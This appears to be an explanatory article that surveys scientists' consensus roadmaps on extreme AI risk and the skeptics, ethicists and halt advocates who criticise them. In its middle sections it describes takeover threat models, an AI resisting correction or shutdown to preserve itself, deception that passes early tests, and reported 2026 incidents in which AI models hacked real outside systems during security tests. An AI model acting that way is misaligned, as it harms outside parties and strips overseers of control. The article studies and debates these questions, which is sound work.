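# Criticism of scientists' consensus roadmaps on AI risk

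## What are the scientists' roadmaps, and who objects to them?

Since 2023, groups of well-known AI researchers, together with economists, lawyers and other scholars, have published joint documents on extreme risk from AI, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. In some they ask governments for new laws, in others they set research priorities, and in one series they only review the evidence. A roadmap here is a document in which many scientists set out the research, regulation or preparation needed to manage extreme risk.

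Unlike roadmaps, open letters are short public statements that people sign to make a demand or give a warning, without a detailed programme. Two open letters from 2023 preceded the roadmaps, and much of the criticism of the roadmaps began as criticism of those letters. "Signatory" covers both people who co-wrote a roadmap and people who signed a letter, though co-writing and signing commit a person to very different things.

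### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to begin a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for *Fortune*, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Two days after the first news reports, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it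 wanted neither a ban on all AI research nor the withdrawal of products already on the market.

The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It names no measure and no deadline. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, kept the text short to open up discussion and to let experts who worried about the most severe risks see how many others did too. It released the statement on 30 May 2023 with *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

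### The policy paper of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published the first roadmap, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which they called a "short consensus paper". Its 24 authors came from North America, Europe, Israel and China. Most were computer scientists, but they also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

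They argued that companies are racing to build generalist AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and might get there within this decade or the next. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system with complex human values so that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. A capable autonomous system with the wrong goals could acquire money and influence, copy itself across servers and evade human intervention. They also described a slower route, in which competition pushes companies, governments and armies to hand decisions to AI because human checking costs too much. This could happen without any AI system trying to take control. Either route could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems.

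The scientists want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to require companies to register the most advanced systems during development, report incidents, and give regulators access before release to test for abilities such as breaking into computers or replicating without human help. Under their proposals, developers would be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it "in response to worrying capabilities". Until such rules exist, the scientists want companies to publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a model shows a stated dangerous ability. They would spare small, predictable models and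 academic research from heavy bureaucracy.

*Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024, with a 25th author. Bengio and colleagues kept the one-third figure and added rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones. They also asked for safety cases, in which the developer must argue that a system is safe enough, so the regulator does not have to prove it dangerous.

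### Evidence reviews and research agendas

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is a different kind of document. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, modeled on the UN climate panel's reports, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, Bengio's institute. Bengio led 96 experts in producing the report, which came out on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

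It tells policymakers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the known countermeasures work, but it recommends no specific policies. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can perform a wide variety of tasks. A good part of the volume covers harms that AI systems already cause, and it treats scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and violations of privacy as well established. The experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe.

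PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again gave no policy recommendations, but they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and pointed readers to a new UN scientific panel for such broader concerns. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control. To manage risk, they favoured defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can work where another fails.

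The Singapore Consensus sets an agenda for researchers. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and settled on research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The full text (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It calls for, among other things, agreed risk thresholds, better quantitative risk estimates, and secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it. Its glossary includes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. It leaves out policy research and stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

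A second meeting in May 2026, with 13 countries present, produced an update in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had persuaded them that prevention alone falls short. Their priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
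- studies of how much a model really adds to a would-be attacker's abilities;
- safeguards that survive when users retrain a model whose weights anyone can download;
- methods to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI.

The authors insist that their paper is "not a policy document", but its executive summary still gives an opinion about policy, even if no bill follows from it. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers won't adopt those methods without stronger incentives and accountability.

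### The policy paper of September 2026

The newest roadmap again gives explicit policy advice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a sharp acceleration in which AI that does AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

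The authors' first concern is visibility, so they say governments should consider making the leading companies report how much of their research AI now carries out and how fast the technology is improving. Governments might also require independent evaluators to examine a system before a company uses it internally. To control the pace of an acceleration, the authors suggest conditions that companies must meet before continuing development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also want governments to have emergency plans, including one for a loss of control.

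Nearly all these measures are worded as things to "consider" ("should consider"), which is softer than the "must be prepared" that Bengio and colleagues used in 2023 about licensing and halting. Chan and colleagues also warn that if the mechanisms they propose are badly designed, a government could use them to slow every company except the one it favours.

### Why critics often treat them as one position

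Bengio's name is on all eight documents: both letters, both policy papers, both evidence reviews and both research agendas. Sören Mindermann, a less famous researcher, had a role in all six roadmaps. The September 2026 paper shares seven of its 22 authors with the 2023 paper. Six of the eight members of the committee that planned the first Singapore Consensus also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, sat on that committee too. The Singapore Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, and Chan and colleagues cite both that report and the *Science* paper for their account of the dangers.

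News coverage obscures the differences further. The extinction statement went out under the heading "Top AI Scientists Warn". More than three years later, on 28 September 2026, Axios covered the new paper in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), with a headline about AI pioneers warning of an intelligence explosion. Anyone who reads only the headlines has seen the same message twice, from some of the same people, and has learned nothing about reporting rules or auditors.

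The documents make different recommendations, and they differ clearly on whether to stop AI development. Still, it is understandable that critics respond to "the AI doom scientists" as a single group.

| Document | Kind | What it contains on stopping development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Open letter | Labs should stop training models beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
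| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Open letter | Nothing |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 and May 2024 | Policy proposal | Governments should be ready to halt systems with worrying capabilities |
| International AI Safety Reports by Bengio, 2025, and Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Evidence review | No policy recommendation |
| Singapore Consensus by Song and colleagues, 2025, and Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Research agenda | No demand to stop; research on red lines and on ways to verify commitments |
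| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Policy proposal | Governments should consider conditions, speed limits and options to pause some research |

An argument against a six-month pause therefore does not apply to a document that recommends no policy. Likewise, the criticism that the one-sentence statement is empty does not apply to the 2023 paper, which proposes many concrete measures. The documents also differ in company involvement. Leaders of the major AI labs endorsed the extinction statement, the 2023 paper lists only universities and nonprofit institutes as its authors' affiliations, and the 2026 paper has authors from three AI companies.

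The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor, so it can't be quoted as the opinion of, for example, Hinton, who served as a senior adviser. A policy paper has no such disclaimer, so its views can be attributed to each co-author.

### Three groups of critics

Skeptics think the roadmaps overstate AI's likely capabilities or the danger of catastrophe. They would prefer rules for particular uses of AI, justified by demonstrated harm, and a market that stays open to small firms and freely available models. Many suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves.

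In this debate, "ethicists" are researchers who study AI's social effects and give priority to discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power. They want governments to act against the harm AI does now and hold the companies behind it accountable.

Advocates of a halt agree with the scientists that AI is dangerous, but reject their solution because they do not believe that research and regulation can make AI safe in time. They want an international agreement to stop the development of more capable AI, or at least of superintelligence.

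These critics raise conflicting objections to the same passages. For example, Bengio and colleagues ask governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt them if necessary. Skeptics object that this would mean licensing machines that do not exist, and that established companies would get the licences first. Advocates of a halt think the plan waits too long, because Bengio and colleagues admit that they would not know how to make advanced autonomous systems safe if someone built them today, yet they would let companies continue until the worrying capabilities appear. Ethicists object that the plan reserves the strongest powers for future systems, although Bengio and colleagues themselves call discrimination by algorithms "already evident today".

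The skeptic and the halt advocate cannot both be right. If extreme risk is remote, a worldwide halt would give up large benefits for very little. If it is near, the skeptic's preference for waiting until harm appears could be fatal. The roadmaps fall between these positions, but that isn't evidence of good judgement, because a middling estimate of a danger can be wrong in either direction. Only evidence about the danger can settle which critic has the better case. The ethicists' complaint is partly independent of that dispute, since biased decisions and exploitative data work deserve a remedy whether or not superintelligence is coming. It depends on the dispute only where it concerns how much money and political attention a speculative harm should get while a documented one goes untreated.

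Critics do not always fit into one group. The linguist Emily Bender argues both that companies oversell language models and that talk of doom hides the harm these models already do, so she is both a skeptic and an ethicist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are best known as skeptics, but much of their work concerns people wronged by faulty prediction software, and both contributed to the International AI Safety Reports. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI, two organisations that want superintelligence stopped, helped with the Singapore Consensus of 2025.

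## Do the roadmaps overstate what AI can do and how dangerous it is?

Skeptics who call the roadmaps alarmist usually make one or more of four claims. They say that AI progress will stall or AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anyone, that loss of control is science fiction, that society will have time to react if something goes wrong, or that the extinction probabilities people quote rest on no sound method. These claims don't depend on one another. Someone can expect AI to keep improving for decades, for example, and still think that talk of a machine takeover is silly.

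Few of these skeptics were answering the roadmaps themselves. Most were answering the one-sentence extinction statement, the general idea of superintelligence, or *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025. Among the roadmaps, the 2023 policy paper by Bengio and colleagues is the easiest to test, because its statements about future AI are now three years old.

### AI as a normal technology

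Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy, but only over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations adapt to it. Rising benchmark scores measure progress in methods. They argue that most benefits and harms arrive only when people deploy AI, so a leap in what AI can do need not cause a leap in its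 effects on society.

Their evidence comes first from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Institutions have reason to adopt newer methods slowly. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis did well in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help detect cases the doctor hasn't yet diagnosed. In other fields, too, people try a technology well before they use it heavily. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to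 show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around production lines.

Another limit is that AI often has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. The authors expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

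In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think that audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and access rights restricted to what a system's task requires can keep even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They also make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

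They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. This includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reports of harmful events, more technical expertise in government, and AI tools for defenders. They contrast resilience with "nonproliferation", their name for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that such limits become unenforceable as training gets cheaper, and that they would also concentrate the market. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a single flaw exposes all of them.

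Much of this list also appears in the 2023 roadmap, including whistleblower protection and expert public institutions. The main disagreement is over licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay deliberately leaves out military AI, although Bengio and colleagues' concern about handing decisions to machines includes armies. The argument that adoption will be slow is weakest for military uses.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered the essay at length. Its members argue that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that hospitals shopping for sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and one study found 76% of them using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because people can talk to a general-purpose model much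 as they would to an assistant, they can adopt it without a purchasing committee or a training course.

These surveys don't fully answer the point about working hours, since a doctor who asks one question a month counts as a user. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could base a national tariff rate on a single session. That seems right for some decisions but not for the economy as a whole. The group's better argument is that its scenario needs quick adoption only in AI companies, government and the military. Slow adoption in hospitals would not protect anyone from a fast-moving AI company, particularly if AI speeds up AI research.

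The group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because they learned inefficiently from their data, and nobody has shown that future AI must share that weakness. The group also questions the supposed ceiling in forecasting and persuasion. Exceptional people keep beating earlier records, so it sees no reason to place the limit exactly where the best humans are now. These arguments show that Narayanan and Kapoor have not established a ceiling, but not that AI will soon learn efficiently.

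### LeCun and Pinker on machine intelligence

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and led AI research at Meta for years, is the most prominent skeptic within the field. He does not dispute that human-level AI is possible. Bengio wrote in a statement to the US Senate that all three laureates estimated it was a few years to a few decades away.

LeCun disputes both the expected route to advanced AI and the idea that it would want to dominate. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that making language models bigger would not be enough, because a machine also needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring an urge to dominate, and that animals evolved this urge because they had to survive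 and compete, a history machines do not share. His 2022 design adds a practical reason to worry less, because engineers would hard-wire the basic costs that the machine tries to minimise and could therefore build limits into it.

In July 2024, Bengio replied to objections like LeCun's, and several others, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He wrote that whether a machine has "true" intelligence is a distraction, because the danger depends on what it can do. He also noted that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. He accepted that progress might stall or continue, and asked only that governments plan for both.

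Bengio gave two ways a machine could acquire a motive to protect itself without having evolved. A few people might deliberately build it that way, or self-preservation could arise as a means to some harmless goal, since a machine can't finish its task if it's switched off.

His answer to built-in limits is more technical. Suppose a developer gives an AI a goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach G without breaking any interpretation of S, there is no problem. If that is hard, the AI has to search for ways to satisfy both, and a capable one will tend to find interpretations of S that satisfy its wording but not its intent, much as tax lawyers do with tax law. LeCun could answer that his cost functions are hard-wired, not written in prose. But somebody still has to specify them correctly, and neither man has shown how to do that for a machine smarter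 than its designers.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a broader complaint about the concept of intelligence. He had doubted AI doom scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such events reward unfair attacks. He apologised for any offence but stood by calling most of the scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

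Pinker's main argument is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow from animals through humans to omniscient machines. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that a later model will be smarter again, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should level off just below human level. He added that skills tend to improve together. Models that translate better also write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training.

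Then he went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is right about the trend. Pinker's point about experiment still holds, however, because a mathematician can settle a question about equations without observing anything, but a machine that can prove hard theorems still has to run trials to find out whether a drug works. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point. It is hard to tell how much this would slow a hostile AI, and some harmful acts need no new science.

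In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his rejoinder of 23 November, Pinker (2026) ridiculed *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He noted that its authors had called 2027 their most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. This point is less damaging than it sounds, because the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. The ridicule also doesn't apply easily to the roadmaps. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI systems in open conflict could use biological weapons, but they offered no storyline or date.

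The two men are also closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's style, that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, but neither wants a ban.

### Is loss of control science fiction, and would there be time to react?

The science writer Philip Ball is more bluntly skeptical. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* challenges the idea that AI could destroy humanity and presents it as a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry may benefit from that story, but judging whether it is true requires examining the steps in the argument.

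Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set these steps out:

1. People find it hard to say exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI is likely to find survival and resources useful for reaching it.
3. AI that improves itself may quickly surpass human intelligence.
4. When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct or switch off the system, it resists.
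5. By then it is capable enough to defeat them.

No step involves consciousness or hatred, so the film comparison is a weak objection. But a skeptic needs to refute only one step to defeat the argument. The roadmaps also describe another route to harm, the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which doesn't require a machine to rebel.

One popular objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, locates the danger in fallible people and not in AI itself. This has some force against the story of an AI takeover, but it isn't a reason to worry less, because human error and malice are already part of the case for concern and AI can make both more dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues count accidents and misuse as one of the two main pathways to extinction in the literature. They cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system designed to create medicinal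 molecules to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons.

Another argument, called Checkpoints for Intervention, is that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good version, arguing that nobody hands important decisions to an untested system. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Regulators can also respond to new dangers, as they did by introducing trading curbs after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

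Checkpoints would fail at the fourth and fifth steps of the takeover story, because a system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass the early tests that catch a clumsier one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's insides, using other AI to catch deception, and protecting the systems the model might attack. The AI Futures Project thinks these defences work against ordinary opponents but fail against a vastly more capable one, just as a good password stops a petty criminal but not a determined intelligence service. The disagreement is therefore about how capable AI becomes before people learn to detect deception reliably. The 2026 update to the Singapore Consensus makes tests that a model can't recognise as tests a research priority, so its contributors evidently don't consider detection solved.

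Time is a problem even without deception. Bengio notes that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2025 safety report, Bengio and the other experts warned that some risks emerge in leaps. Their example was cheating with AI at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Since the harm to schools was not catastrophic, the example supports the claim about speed but isn't evidence of whether a catastrophe would arrive the same way.

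Several real checkpoints had small failures in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Similar episodes at Meta and Google followed, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

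Skeptics were not persuaded. Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran, still thought the doomers were wrong when Lehmann interviewed him in October (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026), and he distinguished what the incidents showed from what they did not. That distinction is fair, because the companies had set these models to attack something, people made the configuration mistake, and no model is known to have sought power or tried to avoid shutdown. In that sense, the incidents were accidents of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

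But the incidents also count against the more reassuring version of the checkpoint argument, which assumes that bad behaviour will show up in a safe setting first. In these cases the tests themselves were unsafe, and outsiders bore the consequences.

### How well has the 2023 paper held up?

Bengio and colleagues hedged with "may" and "could" throughout their paper instead of making a set of forecasts, and they said they did not know how long AI would take to acquire the important abilities it still lacked. This makes it hard for the paper to be wrong, which is a fair complaint. Still, a reader in 2023 would have come away with definite expectations, and the evidence of late 2026 bears on most of them.

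In mathematics, AI has moved faster than the paper suggested. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. When its top tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

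AI models do less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

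The same test supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, but on real work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2.

In the table, "not borne out" means that something has not happened by December 2026, even though the authors set no deadline for it.

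| Statement in the 2023 paper | Status, late 2026 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pace of progress may surprise us again | Borne out | Top tier of FrontierMath fell in 14 months |
| Nothing fundamental makes progress stop at human level | Borne out in mathematics, undecided elsewhere | Navier–Stokes solved; Epoch's staff still outperform models |
| Generalist AI may outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next | Undecided | More than a decade left; the evidence is mixed |
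| Companies are working to make AI more autonomous | Borne out | Models now pursue long tasks as agents |
| Technology companies have the cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger | Borne out as to cash, undecided as to use | Leading companies rarely publish training costs |
| AI is making progress in hacking | Borne out | Models entered real systems in the 2026 tests |
| AI might feign obedience or exploit flaws in its safety objectives | Borne out in part | Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception |
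| AI could enable large-scale crime or terrorism | Undecided | Barriers have fallen, but the resulting harm is hard to measure |
| Companies, governments and armies may cut human checks to keep up | Undecided | Informal use is spreading fast; high-stakes decisions change slowly |
| AI could copy itself across servers and escape human control | Not borne out | No publicly known case of lasting escape |
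| Loss of control could end in mass death or extinction | Not borne out | It has not happened |

Bengio and colleagues based the cash estimate on Alphabet's accounts, which showed $113.8 billion at the end of 2022. They cited estimates of GPT-4's cost that ran from $50 million for training to more than $100 million for the whole process. A run a thousand times as expensive would have cost $50 billion to $100 billion, and Alphabet had just enough cash to cover the higher figure. In the first version, of October 2023, they wrote that companies could scale up this far "soon", but they dropped the word in the revision a month later.

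*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 review, says greater AI capabilities are lowering the barriers to some high-risk activities in crime and terrorism. This agrees with the direction of the 2023 statement, but lower barriers do not mean that a large attack has happened.

Where the evidence is clear, AI progress has matched or exceeded what the scientists described, which weakens the charge that they hyped its capabilities. Skeptics who made specific predictions about the limits of language models did worse. Epoch's results are a reason not to claim that AI can now replace professionals, but the 2023 paper did not predict that it would by 2026.

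### Does good forecasting of capabilities make catastrophe likely?

A good record on capabilities does not extend to the last two rows of the table. Proving theorems shows that an AI is capable, but a catastrophe would also require harmful goals, whether the AI's own or supplied by people, and the failure of every defence. The 2026 incidents are evidence of recklessness and poor containment, but little evidence that a model has a lasting goal it would defend against its makers.

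Bengio and colleagues did not estimate the probability of extinction in 2023, so criticism of such estimates mostly doesn't apply to their paper. It does apply to some of the people involved. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote Hinton as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number". They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three.

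*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that this worry is common among experts, but it does little to establish that 10% is the right figure.

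Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated reliably. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been many accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules are exact, but AI catastrophe has neither a set of similar past cases nor a precise model. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

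The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly more consistent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Governments prepare for nuclear war despite this disagreement.

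The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of similarly treating deep uncertainty as safety. The example is convenient because the pandemic happened, and the group admits that other scares came to nothing. But the group is right that nobody can show a probability is low if nobody can calculate it.

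The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes roughly this position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He supports the institute by calculating that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The multiplication is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that anyone could know whether mathematicians had achieved that reduction, or even whether a given policy had lowered or raised the risk.

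The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Bengio argues that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a justification that reasonable people cannot reject before it restricts what they may build. Both principles are sensible, and how much weight each deserves depends on the measure. Incident reports and whistleblower protection impose little burden and would be useful even if there were no risk of extinction. A licence requirement, or a power to halt development, needs much stronger evidence of danger, and the 2023 paper's good record in predicting capabilities provides only part of it.

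## Is the 2026 warning of an intelligence explosion sound?

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that the pace of AI progress might surprise people again, but they put no number on it. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues calculated that if AI took over all of AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and argue only that the possibility is serious enough for governments to prepare now.

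### How the loop would work

If a company had an AI system that could do the job of an expert AI researcher and cost about as much to run as today's systems, it could run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

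This workforce looks for better algorithms, training data and code. Its discoveries make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run, which has the same effect as enlarging the workforce, so the next improvements come sooner. The 2026 warning focuses on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

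Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The 2026 warning's guess about when AI might do the rest is based on how long people take to do the tasks that AI can finish. That time has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, AI could handle research projects that take people several months by mid-2028, though the 2026 warning describes this extrapolation as tentative.

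### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow or stop the loop, and they don't claim to have ruled any of them out.

The first is diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so a field needs more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, as has happened in chip design, agriculture and drug development. Large teams also duplicate each other's work.

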